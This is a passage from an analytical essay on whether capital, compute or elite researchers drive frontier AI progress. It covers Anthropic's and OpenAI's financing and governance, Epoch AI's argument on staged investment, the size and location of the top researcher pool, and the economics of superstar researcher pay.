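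Lenders have influence through the conditions on their money. Google can delay part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon provides its funding in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of compute capacity, which presumably encourages Anthropic to put more of its work on Amazon's chips. The harshest terms apply when the lab is already in trouble. KSL reports that certain defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due at once and also limit its use of Broadcom's notes to cover them.

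Owning shares gives the suppliers much less influence. Their Class N shares normally carry no vote, and the agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99 percent and Amazon's at 12 percent. Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps don't protect Anthropic much, but a bigger stake would still bring no votes. The shares do give the suppliers a financial interest in Anthropic. Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). If Amazon held back chips from Anthropic to help its own models, it would damage its own investment.

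Broadcom also depends on Anthropic. Anthropic is on course to be its largest compute customer in 2027, and Broadcom has guaranteed the value of equipment built for Anthropic, so it can't easily withdraw. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing amounted to a concentrated bet that two companies would earn enough to support it all.

These arrangements make it hard to separate capital from compute. Google uses both when it offers money that depends on compute agreements. Those who think capital decides can say that Broadcom won a huge customer by lending, as Nvidia has also done, while those who favour compute can reply that Anthropic accepted 9 percent interest and a long list of conditions because it needed the chips. Both readings fit the contracts, and a bank with money but no chips would have had less to bargain with.

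### OpenAI's harder round

OpenAI also sought money that autumn and had more trouble raising it. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and by December it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026). About $11 billion had come in, less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which one financial adviser said that no wealthy client was interested. OpenAI has postponed its own share listing until the first half of 2027.

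Pejic blames OpenAI's finances. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, compared with $17 billion at Anthropic, and its operating loss was 24 times as large, though the two companies' accounts aren't fully comparable. Pejic thinks OpenAI is caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower price than investors paid last time. On this view, OpenAI can't go public at its current valuation, but doing so at a much lower one would raise too little cash and undermine its story of rapid growth.

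OpenAI may be less trapped than that suggests. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the sale, raising $20 billion means giving new investors about 1.6 percent of the company. At half that valuation, it would mean giving them about 3.1 percent, which the existing owners would dislike but could accept. The greater danger is that a falling share price would make staff, lenders and chip suppliers doubt the company at the same time. Investors have objected to OpenAI's price but haven't cut off its funding. It is too early to know whether their objection will leave it with weaker models, because money raised in December 2026 pays for data centres that open much later.

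OpenAI's trouble also raises the question of what attracts capital. Investors preferred Anthropic because it was selling more and losing less, and it was selling more because customers liked its models. Those who favour talent would say that the researchers came first and the money followed, and start-ups that raise large sums on their founders' names alone support this view. Those who favour capital answer that Anthropic needed billions from Google and Amazon before it had much revenue. Both are probably right. Good results attract money, which pays for the compute behind the next results, so capital widens a lead that something else may have started.

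### Money without votes

The main objection to the capital view is that the investors who fund Anthropic don't control it. The seven co-founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined, however many shares investors buy.

Ordinary investors hold Class A shares, with one vote each. The suppliers' Class N shares generally turn into voting shares if a supplier sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a buyer could vote Google's shares even though Google can't. Another class, for employees other than the founders, carries votes only on certain matters.

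Even Anthropic's founders don't choose most of its board. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes control the choice of the other three. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors can therefore justify a decision that costs shareholders money.

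The trust's independence is uncertain. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped pick the first trustees, and Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. These doubts are about whether the trust can restrain the founders, and don't suggest that investors would have the final say if it failed.

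OpenAI also separates ownership from control. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the business, but it alone can appoint and remove directors. One of the foundation's committees can also stop a model's release. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the separation is less complete than it looks.

Those who favour capital reply that a company that constantly needs new money has to please whoever provides it, whether or not they have votes. An unhappy investor can decline to buy the next batch of shares, a lender can ask for a higher rate, and a supplier can hold back the next instalment. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. Anthropic will need investors' goodwill too. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about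 its unique structure?* (2026), it is likely to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

The strength of this reply depends on how soon the company needs money again. Anthropic's revenue nearly covered its operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026, and with another $117.6 billion in reserve it could ignore its investors for some time. But the reserve could shrink quickly. At full delivery, payments to SpaceXAI alone will be more than $9 billion a quarter, close to what Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If revenue stops growing, Anthropic will need to raise money much sooner than the size of its reserve suggests.

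Investors' leverage also depends on whether they can make a specific demand. Thousands of shareholders can sell, and the lower share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money by selling new shares, but they have no practical way to agree on a demand such as "release the model in March". Google can make such a demand, and it has written revenue targets into a contract with Anthropic. The targets give Anthropic a financial reason not to delay a profitable model for long, even for safety. So far there is no sign that this has mattered. Anthropic told investors that it had historically exceeded the targets, and it had drawn none of the $20 billion by the end of June.

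Investors also tend to want simply growth, which pushes a lab towards products that customers will pay for, such as coding tools, and away from research with no buyer. This influences what labs build, but only by favouring revenue in general. An investor who wanted something more unusual, such as a particular safety policy, would have to persuade the founders or be very hard to replace.

### Why investors pay in steps

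Capital may have more influence over the pace of AI than over any one company's decisions. Epoch AI argued in a 2025 essay that investors could pay for a thousandfold increase in compute but won't do it all at once, because nobody knows whether the returns will justify the cost. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, wait for the lab to build and sell something with it, and then decide whether to pay for the next. If the technology disappoints after the first step, they will have lost about 1 percent of the cost of the full expansion.

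According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024 and met with disbelief from investors and chipmakers. Yet an economic model, GATE, implies that the world should immediately invest $25 trillion in AI. Epoch AI finds that result dubious, and actual investment is far lower.

Waiting for results slows development more as projects grow, because bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI calls the time between planning a project and releasing the model its lead time. A lab can rent up to about $30 million of chips with almost no wait, and buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year. A data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years, and one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. At $300 billion, chipmakers would have to build new factories, which takes four to five years. From these figures,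 Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year before investors can see whether it paid off.

When Epoch AI wrote, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and the stock was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but the accumulated delays from longer lead times would push that to around 2035. Epoch AI also expects research to slow, since labs would have less compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

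There are ways round the delay. xAI, Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although one to two years is typical. A government could pay for a very large project without waiting for profits. Investors might also learn to judge a model's commercial value from tests before its release. Epoch AI concedes that the effect could be smaller than its estimate but doubts that any of these would prevent a slowdown.

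The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, which doesn't look like a slowdown, though Epoch AI's forecast covers the total stock of compute and extends well into the 2030s. The contracts fit the argument better. Amazon releases its money in instalments, Google checks revenue first, and SpaceXAI's agreements become cancellable within months. OpenAI's investors offered less than it asked for after seeing its losses. However, Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments into the 2030s whatever the returns, so it has committed to several steps at once even where its backers haven't.

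If investors became more cautious about AI in general, every lab that depends on outside money would have to slow down at the same time. Google could keep going for longer because it has other profits and makes its own chips, so the loss of confidence would slow progress at the frontier and move Google up the ranking. But Alphabet's free cash flow is already negative, and its managers would have to decide how much longer to keep spending.

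## The case that a small pool of researchers decides

Those who think talent is decisive argue that Meta is absent from the frontier, despite its huge spending, because it lacks the right people. Companies can buy chips and raise money, they say, but few people have the judgement to turn these into a frontier model. A recruiter quoted in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article about hiring at Chinese AI companies, said that a company without the right people wastes its compute and data however much it spends.

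*Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, a mid-2025 essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, makes the same argument about American labs. A year earlier, the cost of training had narrowed the field to five labs with rich backers. Then new labs appeared, including Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines and China's DeepSeek, which claimed talent rather than compute as their advantage. Sequoia concluded that compute was becoming abundant and talent was the new bottleneck. Sequoia had invested in SSI, so it had a reason to want others to agree. The essay also assumed that every serious lab has all the chips it needs, which is no longer plausible because TSMC had no wafers left to sell by December 2026. Talent could still be a bottleneck, since talent and compute can be scarce at the same time.

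Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, makes a more technical argument. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) recounts an interview in which Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expects more data and compute to keep bringing progress, but no more leaps like those of the past decade, because current models are much worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. If he is right, the field needs people who can invent new methods. Recruiters, however, mostly look for experience in making current methods work.

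### What experienced researchers know

Chinese researchers call this knowledge a recipe. According to 智能涌现, a recipe covers the model's size, the proportions of different kinds of data, the training route and any useful tricks. Much of it is tacit, learned by doing and hard to write down. A lab could list its final settings on a page, but a reader still wouldn't know why the lab rejected the alternatives or which settings to change for a model ten times larger.

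Part of a researcher's skill is choosing which experiments to run. Suppose two researchers each run 100 experiments a month, and one finds five improvements while the other finds ten. The second researcher uses half as much compute per improvement. Interpreting the results also takes judgement, because an apparent gain may be luck.

Choosing the mix of training data involves similar guesswork. A lab must decide how much web text, code, scientific writing and other material to use. More code usually makes a model better at programming, but it leaves less of a limited training budget for everything else. The best mix for a small test model isn't always the best for a large one, so someone has to judge how the best mix will change with size.

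A large run can also go wrong after it starts. The model's prediction error normally falls as training continues, but sometimes it jumps and doesn't recover. Engineers can go back to a saved copy from before the jump, skip the text used in training just before it, or make the training program adjust the parameters in smaller steps. A wrong diagnosis can waste days of work by thousands of chips. Hardware also breaks, and if each chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 20,000 has a failure about every two hours. The team has to restart quickly each time and recognise when a strange result comes from a faulty machine rather than a flaw in the method.

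Knowledge of failed experiments may be the most valuable part of what a researcher brings to a new employer, because published papers mostly describe what worked. A researcher who has seen a promising change fail at full size can save the new employer from paying to repeat the experiment. 智能涌现 puts the cost of compute for one complete experiment on a large model at tens of millions of yuan, and sometimes more than 100 million (about $15 million).

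According to 智能涌现, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, found that general engineering skill was no substitute for this experience. The former head of its AI team, Seed, was a senior engineer who had worked mainly on search, recommendations and advertising. ByteDance replaced him with Wu Yonghui, who had worked on Google's Gemini models. It also hired Zhou Chang from Alibaba in 2024, and then made rapid progress with models that handle images and video. ByteDance was hiring many other people at the time, so these before-and-after accounts don't show how much any one person contributed.

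Such knowledge is hard to get from a paper, but researchers can easily take it with them to a new job. Some candidates even describe their current team's methods to a rival during the job interview. When experts change jobs, the lab they leave loses part of its lead and the standard of the whole industry rises. This suggests that experienced researchers speed up AI development, but their moves also make it hard for any one lab to stay ahead by employing them.

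### How many people can lead a large run

A recruiter named York told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training. A ByteDance human resources employee gave a similar figure. When the company began recruiting core researchers intensively in 2024, its target list had a few hundred names.

Recruiters build such lists from conference papers, contributions to shared code on GitHub, and technical posts on social media. They also ask people they know, because the best candidates rarely advertise themselves. The lists therefore count only people recruiters have heard of. They can miss someone at a secretive lab and include someone who played a minor part in a famous model. York didn't explain how he reached 200, and recruiters get more business when employers believe that candidates are rare. ByteDance's list is only a weak check, because it covered core researchers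 in general and probably drew on the same public names. It seems safe to say that China has hundreds of these people rather than thousands, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

The pool is small partly because compute is scarce. People can learn to lead a training run on 10,000 chips only at a company that has 10,000 chips, and each such company needs only a few people to lead its runs. Those who favour compute can therefore argue that experts are scarce because chips are scarce, and that more people would gain the experience if more labs had large clusters. Those who favour talent can reply that gaining the experience takes several runs, and that a lab that wastes its first few may not have the money for more.

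Even when researchers are scarce, their employer may be able to replace some of them. One ByteDance employee said the company's AI lab, Seed, keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas so that it can carry on if a rival hires one away. Nearly 70 senior technical staff left Seed in a year. Each researcher has less control over projects at a company that can afford duplicate teams than at a small lab that has no replacement for its one good team.

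Broader definitions give much larger numbers. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that China had 52,000 AI researchers in 2024. That is 260 times York's estimate, but most of those researchers have presumably never worked on a frontier model.

### Where AI researchers work

The best recent data on where AI researchers are located comes from NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, traced the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 conference. Their report, *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, compares them with authors from the 2022 conference.

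| | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors studied | 867 | More than 10,000 |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 57% | 69% |

The two samples differ in more than size. According to *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, produced the 2022 figures by picking 186 papers at random and looking up every author on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. This gave a margin of error of 7 percent. China's 14-point rise is too large to be due to chance in that sampling.

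For 2025, Ma and Yang used the career histories that authors enter on OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's submissions. They included only people with a full record from first degree to current employer, and processed the records with AI coding tools and human checks (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The large sample removes most of the random error, but authors who fill in a full history may differ from those who don't. That difference could more easily explain China's lead over the United States than its whole rise since 2022. The two countries would be level if authors in China were about 20 percent more likely than those in the United States to have complete records. To explain the whole rise, authors in China would have to be about twice as likely to have them, which is hard to believe.

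A separate analysis by *The Economist* supports the trend, finding that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

Ma and Yang attribute the change partly to better jobs in China's AI industry and partly to tighter American visa rules. The United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers from migration, while China had a net loss of 1,729. Those who move to the United States also tend to stay. An earlier Carnegie Endowment study (2025) followed researchers who had published at NeurIPS 2019. According to KrASIA, of 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American organisations in 2019, 87 were still in the United States in 2025 and only ten had returned to China. Chinese employers can hire from one another much more easily than from American labs.

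Counts of conference authors are a loose guide to who can train a frontier model. The Carnegie percentages imply that about 10,500 of the 2025 authors work in China, more than 50 times York's figure of 200. NeurIPS papers cover all kinds of technical AI research, and researchers can do much of it without a large cluster. Frontier labs also keep their most valuable methods secret, so the people who know them may publish little. Google ranked first among institutions in 2022 and Peking University did in 2025, but this could mean that Google's researchers are publishing less, not that Google has fewer good ones.

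Lists of people who worked on particular models are better evidence. 凤凰AI研究院's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国* (2026) cites an analysis by *The Economist* which found that 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. That is far below the 57 percent of conference authors with a Chinese first degree. But half the original staff of Meta's superintelligence lab were from China, according to a leaked list, so the share can differ widely between American labs.

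### What researchers said in 2022

A head count doesn't show whether skilled people limit progress more than chips do. In 2022 CSET asked researchers. It compiled one list of 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI conferences and journals, and another of 3,894 people in industry, found through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete replies and 123 partial ones. If CSET wrote to everyone on both lists, fewer than 2 percent answered. It published the results in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed them.

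The survey asked people about their most significant project of the past five years. Ninety percent said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to its success, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of researchers than for lack of compute, though they revised projects about equally often for either reason. CSET concluded that compute was not an "all-purpose lever" for AI progress.

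The wording of the first question favoured talent. Every research project needs skill, but many don't need much compute, and a researcher whose project used little could truthfully call large amounts of it unimportant. The answers to the questions about budgets and abandoned projects avoid this problem and better support the talent view.

The survey provides little evidence about frontier labs, however. Two-thirds of those who gave complete replies were academics, and it took place before ChatGPT came out. Its highest category of compute use began at 500,000 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour), which a cluster of 20,000 chips completes in 25 hours. So few respondents reported use near the top of the range that Gelles and colleagues had to merge the two highest categories.

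The heaviest users of compute worried more than other respondents about getting enough of it, and they changed their plans more often for lack of it. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people who like compute-intensive methods may choose work that needs them. They also accept that a shortage of compute was holding back work on large general-purpose models, which is what frontier labs do.

The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) judged that demand for AI talent was growing faster than the supply trained at American colleges, but said it could measure demand only to a limited extent. It also covered AI graduates in general, who far outnumber the people able to lead a frontier training run.

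### Billions for companies without products

Investors' willingness to fund famous researchers before they have anything to sell is better evidence about the top of the pool. Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. Three months later it raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation. In 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, although it had no product or revenue. LinkedIn listed 33 people at the company in July 2026, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). At the 2025 valuation, that is nearly $1 billion per employee. Investors must have been paying mainly for Sutskever, the team and whatever ideas they had.

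Investors could have accepted this valuation without expecting SSI to succeed. With Anthropic worth about $1.5 trillion, $32 billion would be a fair valuation for a company with roughly a one-in-fifty chance of becoming worth as much as Anthropic, ignoring the wait for returns and dilution from later share sales. Very few researchers can raise money this way, and those who try and fail don't make the news.

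SSI's later history shows how far reputation can take a lab. Gross left in June 2025 and Sutskever became chief executive. In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) was still reporting rumours of a first product. A month earlier, Nvidia had bought a large stake, which SSI said would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that Nvidia put in $5 billion and received rare access to SSI's secret research. Sutskever said SSI had research worth scaling up and could do so with a large Nvidia computer.

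Nvidia's investment in SSI can be read as evidence for talent, because Sutskever's research attracted the chips, or for compute, because even he needed a chip company to test that research at scale. The investment raised SSI's total funding from about $7 billion to about $12 billion, which would cover less than four months of Anthropic's recent compute bills.

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of more than $10 billion, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*. It released its first model trained from scratch in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the model's size as 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. That is serious engineering for a young company, but the lab admitted that the model wasn't the best available, as Constantin (2026) reported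 in *Thinking Machines Inkling*.

By November Mira Murati's company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, even though a third of its team had left, some of them for Meta (Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*). If investors were paying only for the team, those departures should have lowered the valuation. Perhaps investors value Murati more than the people who left, or now value the company's models and the tools for customising them. Enthusiasm for AI may also have raised the valuation of every lab. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, describes a research lab founded in late 2025 whose valuation quadrupled between January and October.

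Nvidia's involvement makes these prices harder to interpret. In September it was in talks to supply about half of Thinking Machines' new funding (Dina 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). Nvidia sells chips to the labs it funds, and its deal with SSI also drew a customer away from Google's chips. So it can afford to pay more for a stake in a lab than an investor who gains only if the researchers succeed.

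## Why elite researchers are paid so much, and how companies compete for them

Pay is a more direct guide than the price of a start-up to what companies think a researcher is worth, because that price also covers technology and prospects. A few researchers now earn tens of millions of dollars a year. This shows that they are hard to replace, but their contribution to progress may still be modest. High pay therefore doesn't prove that researchers are the decisive input to AI, although people who see talent as the main source of leverage treat it as proof.

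### What researchers earn

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, roughly estimates AI researchers' pay at three levels. Postdocs, who hold temporary university jobs after a doctorate, earn about $50,000 a year. Most researchers at frontier labs earn around $1 million, and superstars earn more than $30 million, or 600 times a postdoc's pay. Ho took the university figures from surveys and ordinary lab pay from a website that collects salary data. The superstar figure is the least reliable because it comes from news reports.

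Anthropic's spending on personnel is consistent with Ho's figure for an ordinary lab researcher. The company spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026 and had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the cost per employee at more than $100,000 a month, or more than $1.2 million a year. That average includes sales staff and lawyers, and a few enormous packages could pull it up.

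Chinese companies pay less, but the differences between ranks are just as steep. 智能涌现 described a pyramid in September 2026:

| Group | Yearly package, in yuan | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers | Above 100 million | A few in each company's model team |
| Well-known senior researchers | Above 10 million | 10 to 20 at each large company |
| Most sought-after new graduates | 5 million or more | Dozens at each company |
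| Front-line researchers | 2 million to 3 million | The largest group of full-time staff |

Doctoral interns in core areas can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. Two years earlier, the average doctoral intern earned 10,000 yuan a month.

ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) gives higher figures, reporting that specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, routinely get 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) or more. That would put many more people in the second row of the table. Both articles rely on recruiters, who have a reason to overstate pay.

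The best long-run evidence comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked academic papers to US Census Bureau employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The estimated earnings needed to be in the top 1 percent rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The gap between the two grew about fivefold. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by 75 percent.

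These figures leave out unexercised stock options and gains on shares, so they understate what the top industry researchers made. The steep rise began in the early 2010s, when faster chips and a large collection of labelled images made neural networks far more useful. Companies were bidding up AI researchers' pay long before the offers that made headlines in 2025.

### What "$100 million" meant

In June 2025 Meta formed a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and began recruiting from its rivals. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the $100 million offered to some people was total compensation, not a signing bonus. The same article cites an unattributed report in Wired that $100 million was the first year's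 pay in larger multiyear deals.

These are very different sums. A signing bonus comes on top of salary and shares. A total of $100 million over four years comes to $25 million a year, but if the $100 million covers only the first year, the whole deal is worth more, perhaps much more. Wired also reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, which Meta spokesman Andy Stone called false. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that many of the published numbers were wrong but acknowledged paying a premium for the best people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*.

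Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, got $200 million over several years. According to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, joined Meta that October for a reported $1.5 billion over six years, or an average of $250 million a year.

Meta pays much of its compensation in shares, usually tied to performance. Employees may have to stay more than four years to receive all of them, and the share price can change in the meantime. Someone who leaves early can lose a large part of the advertised sum. Bosworth said the premium was for a small number of leadership roles, so Meta was partly paying for managers. Even so, a few people clearly earn tens of millions of dollars a year.

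### How small differences in skill become large differences in pay

Ho thinks a researcher can earn 30 times as much as a colleague without being 30 times as good. The economist Sherwin Rosen described a "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in income. The effect depends on two conditions.

Buyers will pay a great deal for someone only slightly better than the next person if two conditions hold. First, one person's work must be able to reach a very large market. Millions of people can stream the same song, but a plumber can mend only one sink at a time. In American pay data, actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while truck drivers at the 90th percentile earn 1.4 times as much as the median driver. Second, quantity must be a poor replacement for quality. A Taylor Swift fan who misses a concert can't make up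 for it by going to two Ed Sheeran concerts.

AI research easily meets the condition about reach, because an improvement to one of OpenAI's models can benefit hundreds of millions of users at once. Ho imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time to show that quantity can't replace quality. A superstar gets insights from three of the experiments, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get insights from the same two experiments.

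The example works only if the very good researchers all miss the same insight. If each of them instead found a random two of the three, a second very good researcher would have a two-in-three chance of finding the insight the first one missed, and the lab could get most of the superstar's advantage by hiring two cheaper people. Researchers who trained at the same few labs may well share blind spots, but Ho knows of no good way to measure researchers' quality. Superstars must also be rare, Ho adds in a note, because one more is worth little to a lab that already has plenty.

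### What a 1 percent gain is worth

Suppose a lab spends $7 billion a year on compute, roughly what Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic in 2025. A researcher whose methods let the lab do the same work with 1 percent less compute saves it $70 million a year. How much the lab should pay that researcher depends on who else it could hire. If the next-best candidate would have saved 0.5 percent, the first researcher is worth an extra $35 million a year. That half-point difference would justify pay at the top of Ho's ladder.

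A researcher's skill becomes more valuable as the company's compute bill grows, even if the researcher gets no better. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, a 1 percent saving was worth about $180 million a year. By the third quarter, it was worth nearly $400 million.

The calculation assumes that the gain applies to everything the lab uses compute for, but a better training method may not reduce the cost of serving customers. It also assumes that the lab knows whom to hire. If it hired ten people at $30 million each and only two found a 1 percent gain, it would spend $300 million a year to save $140 million. The gains also fade as rivals learn the method or invent better ones. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, told The Washington Post that a $100 million researcher could be underpaid if they raised Meta's profits by 10 percent. But he couldn't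 say whether such people earned too much or too little, because nobody yet knew how much AI would change business.

### Secrets, rivals and cash

A lab that hires a rival's researcher also gets what that person learned from the rival's experiments. Contracts that spread pay over several years and tie it to performance suggest that companies are buying continuing work as well. If secrets explained most of the pay, we might expect one large payment on arrival, because a new employer needs to hear a secret only once. However, a long contract discourages the researcher from taking the new employer's secrets elsewhere, so secrets may still explain part of the pay.

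Companies may also pay to keep a researcher away from a competitor. 宁明亮Seerning (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that buyers base their bids on how much they would lose if a rival hired the person. Suppose two labs want the same researcher, and whichever hires them will take $50 million a year of business from the other. Each lab would then be $100 million a year better off hiring the researcher than losing them to its rival. Each could sensibly bid up to that amount, although the labs' combined income is the same either way.

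At least one Chinese company seems to think like this. An employee told 智能涌现 that the company had listed the ten most important people at a rival and was trying to hire them all. If they refused, it encouraged them to start their own companies and offered to help find investors. This wouldn't bring their skills to the company, but it could take them away from the rival. The account comes from one anonymous person, so it doesn't show how common the tactic is.

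A company's wealth affects how much it can bid for researchers. 宁明亮Seerning compares a rumoured package of 8 million yuan for a new graduate with Tencent's capital spending of 52.78 billion yuan in a single quarter, and predicts that pay will fall if the big bidders run short of cash. Pay also depends on competition. Meta paid enormous sums only to people whom other rich companies also wanted. It cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025, the month Tulloch joined, and planned 8,000 layoffs across the company for the following May.

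Meta's hiring drive is the closest thing to a test of what elite researchers add, because the company already had plenty of chips and money. Its new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, ten months after Meta formed the division. Another model, still in development, fell short of Google's Gemini in some internal tests, according to The Next Web. This is weak evidence against the talent view, because ten months is a short time and Meta may have chosen or managed its recruits badly. But if Meta had lacked only a few top researchers, hiring at least 16 scientists and engineers from rivals should have helped more quickly.

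### Why scarce compute raises researchers' pay

A shortage of chips can make good researchers more expensive. Suppose a lab has 100 ideas, ten of which will work, but only enough compute to test ten. Someone who picks at random will find one good idea on average. A researcher with better judgement might find three, and the lab will pay well for the extra two. If the lab could test all 100 ideas, both people would find all ten good ones, and the lab would have no reason to pay more for better judgement about which ideas to test.

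More compute can also raise researchers' pay, because the same percentage gain in efficiency saves more money on a larger compute bill. Akcigit and colleagues similarly argue that top salaries rose in the 2010s because chips, data and methods improved together, which increased what a company could earn from a good researcher. This is typical of complements, which are inputs that make each other more valuable.

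Researchers therefore earn the most when their employer has an enormous amount of compute but still too little to test everything, as the frontier labs do in 2026. People who think compute is the bottleneck can reasonably argue that superstars are paid partly for saving scarce chips. If they are right, high pay can't settle the dispute in favour of talent, because we would also expect it if compute were the bottleneck.

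### Compute, status and shares

Labs use compute to recruit people as well as to train models. Zuckerberg told The Information that having "the most compute per researcher" helped Meta attract the best people. A company can raise that ratio by buying chips or by keeping its team small. If it has 100,000 chips, each researcher gets 1,000 on a team of 100 but only 100 on a team of 1,000. A researcher who wants to try ambitious ideas might accept less money to join the smaller team.

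Top researchers also consider a lab's chances of leading the field and whether they trust its leaders to use that position responsibly, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Others want authority. Recruiters for Chinese companies tell researchers at OpenAI that they are one of hundreds there but could run a department in China. Tencent has put researchers from Silicon Valley in charge of teams as soon as they arrived. One start-up won a doctoral student from a rival by offering a teaching post at a Shanghai university.

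Some recruiters also press candidates to decide quickly. 智能涌现 describes companies that pay a signing bonus of three months' salary to a graduate who joins within a week of the offer, two months' salary to one who joins within two weeks, and nothing after three weeks. This leaves the graduate less time to use the offer to get a better one elsewhere.

Shares let a young company compete with richer ones. In 2024 OpenAI's stock pay grew more than fivefold to $4.4 billion, substantially more than its revenue. Employees of a private company can't sell shares on a stock exchange, so some labs arrange private sales to investors. In October 2025 more than 600 OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, an average of roughly $11 million each, according to 宁明亮Seerning. Seventy-five of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. When Anthropic offered its staff a similar sale in April 2026, many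 preferred to keep their shares.

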